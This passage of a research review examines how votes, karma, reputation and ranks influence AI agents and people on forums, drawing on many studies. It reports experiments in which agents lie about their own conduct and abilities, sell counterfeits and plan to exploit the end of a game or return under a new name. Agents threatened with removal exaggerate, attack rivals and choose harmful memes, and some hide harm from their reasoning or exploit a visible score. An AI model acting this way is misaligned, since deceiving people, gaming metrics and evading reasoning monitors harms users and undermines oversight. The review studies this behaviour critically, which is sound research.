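| 0.5 | 4.1 points | 750 |
| 0.7 | 7.7 points | about 6,400 |
| 0.9 | 14.6 points | about 293 million |

At λ = 0.5, the early error fades at the same rate as the sampling error in a poll, which is proportional to 1/√n. Above 0.5, it fades more slowly than sampling error. At λ = 0.9, the early error still disappears in theory, but no forum post will attract 293 million votes. Hashemi and colleagues say their models might have corrected themselves in a longer run, but the last row shows how little that might help in practice.

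*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives an example that corresponds to λ = 0.5. Only 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happen to pick it. Newcomers then pick it 55% of the time, halfway between the two figures. This majority is smaller than the early one, so each later group sees weaker support for the worse option until the better one takes the lead.

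The worse option can stay ahead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as their predecessors did. Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier human studies and found that newcomers chose it less often than that. In one, Salganik and Watts had swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on. The swap put the less appealing song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the better song then gained ground. Van de Rijt also ran longer trials on seven new choices between two options, and the better option eventually won in every one.

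### When the majority gets more than its share

The formula with λ always allows recovery, because a newcomer never fully follows a misleading majority. Language models sometimes do more than follow the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs" or "globalism" and "nationalism", in populations of 50 agents. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' current opinions and stated which of the two it wanted to support, with no memory of its own earlier answer.

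Let m be the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For nearly all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose A followed an S-shaped curve,

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias towards A. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0. If β is greater than 1, the response to a moderate majority can be larger than the majority itself.

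With β = 2 and h = 0.2, for example, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when opinion is evenly split. But if 80% of the population already holds B, the next agent chooses B 83% of the time, and the majority for B grows until it settles at about 94%. The population drifts back to A only if the share starting with B is below a tipping point of about 72%. This population would fail van de Rijt's test for self-correction, although every agent in it favours A when opinion is evenly split.

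In general, the population can stay stuck on the opinion it likes less if β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for every model and pair. The condition was met by more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then started simulations with 95% of the agents on the less preferred side, and the condition correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered. When Gemma chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, it always returned to renewable energy.

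A population can also stay misled after the agents responsible have left. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents who never changed their opinion to a population of 50 ordinary ones, then removed them. On one question about gender, the ordinary agents kept the new opinion. On energy, even 225 such agents made no lasting difference, but the researchers report that for some pairs fewer than 10% were enough. The agents respond to the opinions they see listed, so a few accounts that post constantly could have the same effect as a larger group.

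The word "misalignment" in the paper's title is too strong for some of these results. It means only that a population has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, such as dogs instead of cats. The setup also encouraged imitation. Agents had to choose between two labels, with no arguments for either and little or no reasoning, and the list of other agents' opinions was almost the only information in the prompt. A forum post gives an agent text to judge as well as a vote count, which probably weakens the majority's influence.

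Both formulas leave out the size of the crowd, so they treat 3 votes against 1 the same as 300 against 100, although the larger count is much better evidence. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar simplification on agents deciding whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Predictions based only on the fraction that had shared it were wrong, and the errors grew when some agents followed many more accounts than others. When the researchers measured how a single agent responded to both the number of accounts it followed and the number that had shared the post, they could predict how far a post would spread through a whole network.

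### Whether better models herd less

Among the 13 models in the song experiment, those that scored higher on a general capability index diverged less from their independent choices, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. All 13 are now at least a generation old. If the trend holds, current models would herd less on a task this simple.

By contrast, De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models followed the majority more closely. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes agents that assessed applications one after another. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. However, the large models might have reached the same verdicts separately,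 so their agreement is not necessarily herding.

Reasoning may explain much of the conflict. De Marzo's team turned it off or kept it to a minimum, whereas the most independent models in the song experiment all used it. Size alone made no consistent difference there. Of the three Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter version stayed closer to its independent choices than the 4-billion or 27-billion version. Still, reasoning did not make the models ignore popularity, which came up in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in every log.

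A crowd's influence on a model also depends on how certain the model is and who is in the crowd. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models were less likely to adopt other agents' wrong answers when they had been more confident in their own. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a wrong majority had more influence when it belonged to the model's own group and less when it belonged to another group. Agents on a forum made for agents may well regard the other voters as part of their own group. On a replica of Moltbook, Zhang and colleagues found that apparent consensus misled OpenClaw agents more than any other sign of credibility did, in up to 61% of cases.

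### Counts on a crowded page

A real page shows an agent many posts at once, along with other cues. In Peng and colleagues' simulated Weibo, the agents read a post without responding in 73% to 98% of cases, depending on the conditions. They were far more likely to like or share a post with high popularity counts. When the list of posts was shortest and the agents had no information about what other users usually did, the statistical model estimated a 6% chance of a response to a post with no earlier engagement. Raising the post's popularity score by one unit on a logarithmic scale increased that chance to 86%.

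Most of that jump may not be due to the counts. The counts built up naturally, so a post that appealed to the agents would collect likes early and keep collecting them, even if no agent paid attention to the numbers. The song experiment avoids this problem by comparing worlds with and without counts.

Peng's team varied the length of the list and what the prompt described as normal behaviour. Lengthening the list from about 7 posts to about 33 made agents less likely to respond to any one post. It also slightly weakened the link between a post's popularity and the agents' responses, except when the prompt said that users mostly repost. With that prompt, the link became much stronger as the list grew, and popular posts in long lists received most of the responses. An agent's sensitivity to counts can therefore vary even when the model stays the same, and one line in an instruction file might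 change it considerably.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated how badges and list positions on shopping sites affect an AI agent's choice between otherwise identical products. In tests from September 2025, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 9, and a place in the top row roughly doubled them. The platform awards the badge, so an agent that trusts it relies on the platform's formula as well as on other customers.

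### Remedies

Hiding the counts reduced herding the most in the song experiment. Two groups of agents that saw no counts made nearly identical recommendations, while groups that saw a ranked list differed about eight times as much. Showing the counts in ranked rather than random order raised divergence in 12 of the 13 models, by about 65% on average, so a forum could remove some of the herding by shuffling its feed.

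But hiding the counts also removes useful information. Van de Rijt suggests that the counts helped later visitors to the Music Lab find good songs, because early visitors had to pick from 48 unknown titles and often missed the best ones. On a forum full of poor posts, an agent that can't see the counts might spend most of its reading on them.

A compromise would be to hide the counts only at first. If two posts are equally appealing and votes are independent, one post's share of their combined votes has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points after 30 votes and about 3 points after 300. Revealing the counts after 300 votes would therefore give later readers a smaller error to copy. None of these experiments tested such a delay, and it would help little on a forum where most posts never get 30 votes.

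Hashemi and colleagues also let agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of 4. The average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. Unpredictability fell by only about a sixth. Reading more posts gives unpopular ones a chance of being chosen, but the agent has to process three times as much text. Making the models' output less random did not help, and the average divergence of the non-reasoning models rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

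Instructions have mixed results. When the prompt told the shopping agent to ignore position, the advantage of the top row fell from a factor of about 1.9 to 1.5, but the badge still multiplied the odds of selection by more than 4. Also telling the agent to put price first cut the badge's effect to a factor of 1.3. Giving the agent a clear criterion seems to have protected it better than a warning did, but it also made the agent give less weight to customer ratings, even though the ratings may be useful.

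Dissent can also reduce conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. According to van de Rijt, 37% of answers followed the actors, but only 9% did when one person had given the right answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* adapts this idea by adding different wrong answers to break up the majority.

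Any such remedy could also make an agent ignore a majority that is right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and found that most remedies that helped a model resist wrong answers also made it less willing to accept correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions that a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on very difficult science questions and on questions of fact. When Wren compares backup tools, it can check some claims in the documentation, but it cannot work out which tool loses data after six months of use. For that question, the experience behind other agents' votes may be its best evidence.

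## When the agent itself carries a reputation or a rank

Wren's profile shows its karma to every visitor. Another agent can check it before deciding whether to trust Wren's bug report or help Wren with a task. Because others will see the record, Wren has a reason to treat even strangers well, but also a reason to make the record look better than its conduct.

### The donor game

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone so that third parties will help you later. Researchers usually study it with the donor game. In each round, the program randomly pairs agents as donor and recipient. The donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 2. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that the game is appealing because it removes direct repayment, so a selfish donor has no reason to give except its reputation.

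If everyone gives, each agent gains 1 point over two rounds, one as donor and one as recipient. An agent that keeps its point and still receives 2 does better, but only if its partners don't know what it did. Let c be the cost of giving, b the benefit to the recipient, and q the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. Suppose the other agents give to everyone except recipients they know to have refused. Over two rounds, an agent that always gives earns b − c, while one that never gives earns (1 − q)b on average. Giving pays if

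b − c > (1 − q)b, or qb > c.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, giving pays if donors know the record more than half the time.

Agents must also value future points enough. If a point in the next round is worth γ points now, the condition becomes γqb > c. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, proved that when the game has no fixed end and γ is at least c/b, selfish agents can sustain giving even if their only information about strangers is what past recipients say in public. They can also get stuck in a state where nobody gives, because a good record then earns them nothing. If everyone knows which round is the last, selfish agents never give. A good record has no value in the last round, so nobody gives then. That makes a good record worthless in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

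The effect of a reputation depends on what the record contains. The simplest record, the image score, rises by one for each gift and falls by one for each refusal. A donor who refuses to help a known cheat therefore loses the same point as one who refuses an honest partner, and can protect its score by giving to cheats too. The norms that keep cooperation stable let a donor refuse a recipient with a bad reputation without damaging its own. This requires knowing whom the donor refused, which a single running total such as karma does not record.

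### Records and gossip among language agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment with language agents. Twelve agents running the same model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, without being told how many there would be. A donor could give any share of its units to a recipient, which received double that amount. Before deciding, the donor saw what share the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. After the game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

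On average, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-4o's agents ended up poorer in all five runs. Claude's agents failed to build cooperation in two of their five runs. In those two, the first generation had given an average of 44% and 47%, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the theory, since a good record brings little benefit unless enough agents reward it.

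Every version of the experiment included some record of past giving, so the best evidence that the record mattered comes from shortening it from three rounds to one. This weakened cooperation among Claude agents and removed the gains in some Gemini runs. Some of the growth in giving may also have come from selection, since the program discarded the poorer half of each generation. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), for example, agents in one condition came to use fewer tokens and answer less accurately, although the researchers never told them the payment rule or gave them any feedback.

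Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, with eight models and no selection between generations. All agents were told to pursue their own long-term benefit in a donor game with no fixed end. In one version, each recipient also posted a comment about the donor that every agent could read. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
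| DeepSeek V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Gossip increased giving in every model, though the results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely between runs. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models seem to have given because it benefited them. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused to give even with gossip, whereas some chat models gave anyway. A reputation system may therefore work well on a reasoning agent until the agent expects to leave.

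In another test, two added agents never gave, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and stopped giving to the attackers.

Votes may work less well than comments. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 1 or a 0, giving fell sharply unless the agents shared a convention about what the numbers meant. Even with that convention, several models gave less than they had with comments. An upvote contains about as much information as a 1, and voters on a forum may not agree on whether it means "true", "useful" or "funny".

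Reputation also helps agents choose their partners. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents rate each other, gossip and cut ties. In three scenarios, cooperation lasted with this system and collapsed without it, and removing any one component reduced cooperation. The agents preferred to pass on praise rather than criticism, and they isolated exploiters. Isolation protects the other agents even if the exploiter never improves, so a well-functioning community doesn't prove that reputation has changed any agent's behaviour.

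### When others will see the choice

Agents learn from gossip whom to trust, and gossip also makes their own conduct public. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. In half of the trials, the prompt said that the agent's choice would go on its public record for future opponents to see. In the other half, it said the choice was anonymous.

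Three reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public. Two instruction-tuned models, which answer without extended reasoning, cooperated 3.9 points more often in public overall, but less often at some opponent scores. The opponent's reputation affected cooperation more than the agent's own. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-reputation opponents than with low-reputation ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that a partner's reputation affected cooperation when the same two players met repeatedly.

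This is the most direct test of whether an agent guards its own reputation, because only the description of who would see the choice changed. But the five models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The extra cooperation benefits an opponent whatever the agent's motive, but a reputation based only on these reasoning models' public choices would overstate how often they cooperate in private by nearly 12 points.

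An audience can also change an agent's style without changing its conduct. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), models wrote more when the prompt mentioned an audience and used a more varied vocabulary when it mentioned monitoring.

### Earning a good record or faking one

To distinguish an earned record from a faked one, an experiment must measure conduct separately from the record and let the agent change one without the other. Jung's game does not meet these conditions, because an agent can look cooperative only by cooperating. Zhu and colleagues met both in an extension where donors could publish reports on their own behaviour. The strong reasoning models mostly gave and reported truthfully. Weaker models sometimes refused to give but claimed to have given, which lowered their own long-run payoffs.

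Agents can also benefit from lying. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Ying and others had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions as they went. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues built an online market in which GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers (*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, 2026). Buyers saw each product's advertised quality and the seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, but learned the product's true quality only after paying. A seller made $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality product, $1 on an honestly advertised low-quality one, and $6 on a low-quality one advertised as high-quality.

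Cheating earns the seller $2 more than an honest high-quality sale, but the seller loses money overall if the bad rating loses it even one later sale worth $4. This deterrent disappears when the seller is about to leave the market or can return under a new name, and it is weaker while ratings are slow to appear. The sellers seemed to notice these weaknesses. When the researchers asked about their plans, every seller intended to take advantage of the final rounds, 63% to come back with a clean record, and 43% to exploit the early rounds before ratings caught up. Asking about such plans may have suggested them, so the sales are better evidence. On average, 45.8 of 357 sales in each run were counterfeit, or about 13%.

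In a second version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. Losing the deposit turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Counterfeits fell to 14.0 of about 462 sales, or 3%, and both sellers and buyers were better off. The deposit works even on a seller who will make no later sales, because the penalty does not depend on them.

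Every version of the market displayed ratings, so the experiment cannot show how much cheating the ratings prevented. The size of the deposit's effect is also uncertain. In separate runs, where sellers could message one another and faced financial pressure, there were only 7 to 10 counterfeits per run with ratings alone. During a simulated price war, the deposit made little difference.

### Ranks, tournaments and the threat of removal

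A rank gives an agent a reason to hold others back, because only one agent on a forum can be first, whereas all of them can have a good reputation. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between ways of dividing points with a peer. Some models gave up some of their own points to reduce the peer's advantage, while others took as many as they could.

Competition can also encourage copying. In *CSP* (2025), agents rewrote documents over several rounds to climb a search ranking. Agents running Gemma copied their rivals more than those running Llama, and their documents became similar sooner. Copying a better document may improve an agent's own, but it may also replace accurate content with whatever the ranking favours. *RLRF* (2025) checks for this by measuring how faithful each revised document is to the original, as well as how often it wins.

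Some of the effects are good. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes a simulated market in which competing agents imitated one another and also tried to stand out. A few agents pulled ahead, but product quality improved overall.

Harm was clearer when models were threatened with removal. El and Zou trained models to compete for an audience, but Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, only changed the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 worked on questions together, first with an ordinary debate prompt and separately with one that said there would be a single winner and the loser "will be removed from the platform". Under the second prompt, the models exaggerated their own contributions, used more alarmist language and attacked one another. On persuasive essays, an AI judge's score for this behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18, while the share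 of factual claims that held up fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Accuracy on difficult search questions fell only from 0.24 to 0.20. The prompt introduced the contest and the threat together, so either could have caused the change.

The competing agents boasted less and were less aggressive when a judge commented on the quality of their work. Their factuality on research questions also rose from 0.10 to 0.21, but their accuracy on search questions halved. A judge that favoured certain agents regardless of their work encouraged flattery. The agents also competed less aggressively when they voted on which proposal was worst and saw the result, so votes can help if they are about the work.

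*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a threat of replacement. In each round, an agent read about a news event, chose a meme and a community to post it in, and earned simulated karma. Some memes were harmful, with slurs or invented claims about public figures, and the prompt included a warning that moderators might remove them. In the high-pressure version, the agent had to reach a karma target or leave the simulation. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%.

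The researchers also tested parts of the pressure separately on three models. A higher target alone raised harmful choices by an average of 9.3 points, and adding the threat of elimination brought the increase to 29.3 points. But adding a history of losses to the prompt reduced the increase to 14.4 points, which is odd if more pressure leads to more harm. The samples may be too small for precise comparisons, since GPT-5.1's percentages are consistent with as few as 23 choices per condition. The threat probably increases harmful choices, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

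The agents chose harmful memes from the first round, and the rate showed no clear trend afterwards, so they did not learn this behaviour from their scores. It was also not in-context reward hacking, because harmful memes earned less karma on average than the alternatives once removals were counted.

The threat also changed what agents wrote about their choices. Under low pressure, GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme, but under high pressure it did so only 43% of the time. In a further test, three models that advised a client instead of playing for themselves mentioned harm more often, by 12.6 points, but also chose harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points. An agent with something at stake may therefore mention harm less often without behaving any worse, which is a problem for anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning. However, the measure only searched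 for certain words, so it could miss concerns that an agent phrased differently.

Finally, Sakib and colleagues put the ten models in one tournament where each could see the others' karma. The three with the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and the two with the most came last. This does not show that restraint helps an agent win, because each agent ran a different model, and the two at the bottom were fairly small ones that may have played badly for other reasons. Agents chose harmful memes about equally often when they were above the median (37.2%) and below it (37.8%), which suggests that falling behind did not by itself lead to worse behaviour.

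There is little controlled evidence on the effect of rank itself. None of these experiments randomly told the same agent that it was third or fortieth while keeping its score and everything else the same, so it is hard to separate the effect of rank from the effect of having a score at all. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), coding agents exploited a visible score, rather than a rank, in 403 of 1,326 runs. A test with Wren would keep its posts and karma fixed and change only the position on its profile. A second version would also tell Wren that its owner plans to replace it with a higher-ranked agent. Independent reviewers would then judge whether Wren's next posts were more useful, and the researchers would check whether it had started downvoting its rivals.

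## What likes and upvotes do to people

Many expectations about agents on forums come from research on people. That research is easy to misread, because an author's votes can rise for three different reasons: the author may post more often, write differently, or reach more readers. If an author publishes n posts, each post reaches v readers, and a share r of those readers upvote it, then

votes = n · v · r.

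Suppose Wren publishes 10 posts that reach 50 readers each, and 4% of the readers upvote, giving 20 votes. If Wren then publishes 12 posts that reach 80 readers each, the total rises to about 38, even though readers like the posts no better than before. Better writing would raise the share of readers who upvote, but that share can also rise while the writing stays the same.

### Likes and the pace of posting

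A rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that releases food, presses the lever faster when food comes at a higher rate. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people similarly post more often when they receive likes at a higher rate. They analysed about a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three photo-sharing forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

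Their model treats each post as a decision about how long to wait. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. Let τ be the gap between two posts, R the number of likes, C the person's sensitivity to effort, and R̄ the person's running estimate of the average net reward per unit of time. The model scores each post as

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ.

A positive δ means the post did better than usual, and the estimate R̄ then goes up by a fraction of δ. The person also adjusts the gap by trial and error. If the gap was longer than last time and δ was positive, later gaps tend to get longer. If δ was negative, they tend to get shorter.

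If the likes per post do not depend on the gap τ between posts, the best gap is easy to calculate. Each post brings a net reward of R − C/τ, so the reward per unit of time is R/τ − C/τ², which is highest at τ = 2C/R. Someone who starts to get twice as many likes per post should eventually wait half as long between posts.

For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a constant average pace did. Gaps between posts on Instagram were about 18% (8 hours) shorter when a person's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8% to 18% shorter. One group of users hardly responded to likes at all.

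Other things could explain part of this pattern. For example, people on holiday may take better photographs and also post more of them. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people shared memes for 25 minutes and received random numbers of likes, supposedly from other participants. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

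That response is weak, because the average number of likes differed by a factor of three and the best gap between posts should have differed by as much, though 25 minutes may be too short for people to adjust fully. The experiment also can't show what people learn to post, because the likes were random and no kind of meme got more than another. Lindström and colleagues point out that their model covers only the timing of posts.

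### Likes and moral outrage

Better evidence that likes change what people write comes from Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political on average, had tweeted about a passenger dragged off an overbooked United Airlines plane.

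When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. The analysis adjusted for how much each user tweeted and for feedback on their other tweets, so more frequent posting doesn't explain the increase. The effect is small, equivalent to writing 102 or 103 outraged tweets instead of 100. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects can build up over time, but they found that feedback mattered less to people who had been tweeting for longer, which limits the build-up.

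Users whose contacts had more extreme political views expressed more outrage, even after adjustment for the users' own views, and they responded less to likes. But outraged people may seek out such contacts, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments, with 120 people each, to test whether the network itself affects outrage. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. One group saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other saw only neutral tweets. Participants then chose 30 times between posting a tweet that expressed outrage and posting a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice received.

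In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. Before receiving any likes, about 83% of the people who had seen outraged tweets chose outrage, compared with about 37% of those who had seen neutral tweets. Both groups chose outrage more often as the likes came in, and the group that had seen neutral tweets changed faster. In the second experiment, people earned more likes for matching the style of the 12 tweets they had seen, and those who earned likes for neutral tweets learned to post more of them. Likes can therefore decrease or increase how often people express outrage, depending on what the audience rewards.

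These participants picked from ready-made tweets and had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible, so the experiments show that people can learn from likes when that is their task. The Twitter records are a better guide to how much people do so unprompted, and the effect in those records was a few per cent.

### After a downvote

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) examined 42 million comments on four sites, including CNN and Breitbart. It found that people neither posted less nor posted better comments after a downvote, contrary to the simplest account of reward and punishment.

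To separate the writing from its reception, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to predict a comment's proportion of upvotes from its words alone. They used this prediction, q, as a measure of the text's quality. If p is the actual proportion, p − q shows how much better or worse readers treated the author than the text would suggest. They then paired authors with similar histories who had written comments with the same q, one received well and the other badly, and examined each author's next three comments.

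Text quality (q) fell after a bad reception but did not change consistently after a good one. Readers also judged downvoted authors more harshly than their text warranted. On CNN, when a downvoted author commented again in the same discussion, the proportion of upvotes was 48 percentage points lower than predicted from the text. An author's falling score can therefore reflect worse writing, a worse reputation, or both.

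Authors posted 30% more often after a bad reception, 20% more often after a good one, and 15% less often after no feedback. Those who received no feedback were also the most likely to leave.

The finding on quality is less secure. The predictions accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in human ratings of 171 comments. Two comments with the same q may also come from people in very different moods. An angry author may write something provocative, get downvoted, and then write three worse comments because of the anger rather than the downvotes.

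*What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Deolankar, Fong and Sriram followed 17,525 users for 61 days. Reddit, like Moltbook, gives each user a public karma total. The researchers assumed that people notice a fall from 101 to 99 more than a fall from 102 to 100, although both are two points, and compared users on that basis. Those who had the more noticeable fall posted more afterwards, and tended to keep doing so until their karma had recovered. They also stayed in the communities that had downvoted them.

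In a separate analysis, the University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* found that users whose strongly worded comment fell to a score below zero tended to write more mildly the next time they discussed the topic. The researchers compared these comments with others by the same user whose scores had dropped without changing sign. They found no equivalent effect of upvotes on tone. The comparison leaves out anyone who stopped writing about the topic.

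Both studies found that people post more after downvotes. Their findings on how the writing changes conflict less than they seem to, because a milder comment is not always a better one, and Cheng's q measures how well readers usually receive the words used. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) reports that a restaurant review site had fewer but better reviews after it disabled downvotes, which fits Cheng's results on both quantity and quality.

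### One random upvote

Votes can also attract more votes even when the text stays the same. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor demonstrated this in *Social influence bias* (2013), using a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave some comments an extra upvote and others an extra downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

The next person to see a comment with an extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. If 5 viewers in 100 would normally have upvoted the comment, between 6 and 7 would with the extra upvote. The final scores of these comments were 25% higher on average. An extra downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also prompted other readers to correct it with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out.

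At least part of the upvote's effect was a change of opinion, not just an influx of people who like to vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the extra votes attracted attention and more voting, but that the proportion of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users. The effect appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news.

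The extra upvote raised r in the formula, even though the author had done nothing to earn it. On a site that ranks posts by votes, it would also raise v. An author who gets lucky early, like some of the bands in the Music Lab, can therefore seem to improve without learning anything.

### Popular posts and awards on Reddit

*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) gives the most optimistic account of upvotes. It uses 11 million Reddit posts from 2020 to compare users whose post scored in the top quarter for its community with similar users whose post scored in the bottom half. The table shows how much the high-scoring users' later posts changed over two weeks, relative to the other group's. Cohen's d expresses each difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

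| Outcome | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | +57.1% | 0.14 |
| Posts per day | +2.2% | 0.04 |
| Posts removed by moderators per day | −2.6% | −0.02 |
| Difference in text from the successful post | +0.3% | 0.01 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that upvotes encourage people to write better posts. People whose posts were upvoted later received much higher scores, but they posted only slightly more often and broke the rules only slightly less, and their later posts were no closer in wording to the successful one. They may have improved in ways that the other measures missed, for instance by choosing better pictures.

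But the way the researchers selected authors could also produce higher scores. They included only people who had posted in the previous two weeks without reaching the top quarter. For example, 1,000 skilled authors might reach it with half their posts and 1,000 ordinary authors with a tenth. Everyone publishes one post, and the researchers keep those who miss, which leaves 500 skilled and 900 ordinary authors. On their second post, 340 succeed and 1,060 fail, and each group includes 250 skilled authors. On their third, 39% of the successful group reach the top quarter, compared with 19% of the other group, even though nobody has learned anything. Lambert and colleagues matched authors on their earlier scores, but that would make no difference in this example because the two groups had identical records before the second post.

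Burtch and others, in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022), randomly and anonymously gave Reddit's Gold award to posts by 905 users. The award led recipients to write longer and more frequent posts, especially if they were new to the community. It also made their later posts more like their earlier ones.

A later experiment on the same site did not find the increase in activity. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Oda, Makovi and colleagues gave one-dollar awards to fairly inexperienced users (*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, 2026). Each award came from either an account that looked human or an obvious bot, with a message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The experiment had nine conditions, including a control group, and 2,442 observations. In the 12 hours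 after an award, no award group posted significantly more than the control group.

Oda and colleagues did find a few differences. Users who won a bot's lottery posted less than the control group, and in a less positive tone. Users whom an apparent human had praised for moral integrity received more votes on their later posts. But the researchers dropped their planned correction for multiple comparisons. They compared eight kinds of award with the control group on nine measures of posting and its reception, which makes 72 comparisons. Four of these passed the usual 5% threshold, and about 3.6 would be expected to pass by chance if awards had no effect. The clearest result, which is not among the 72, is that recipients were more likely to send a private reply to an apparent human than to a bot.

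The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. The earlier awards were anonymous, and Reddit has since withdrawn its award system and brought back a more commercial one. Burtch's team also had about three times as many people in each condition, so Oda's team could have missed a modest benefit. Oda and colleagues speculate that people may have become wary of easy praise online, but their experiment can't establish that. Awards are rarer than upvotes and cost somebody money, so neither result applies directly to ordinary votes.

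### Where agents differ

Findings about the pace of posting are the least likely to apply to agents. Wren follows the instructions in its heartbeat file on when to post and doesn't tire from posting, so the effort term C in Lindström's model has no obvious counterpart. Wren could skip a visit or post twice, but votes could influence that choice only if they were in its context.

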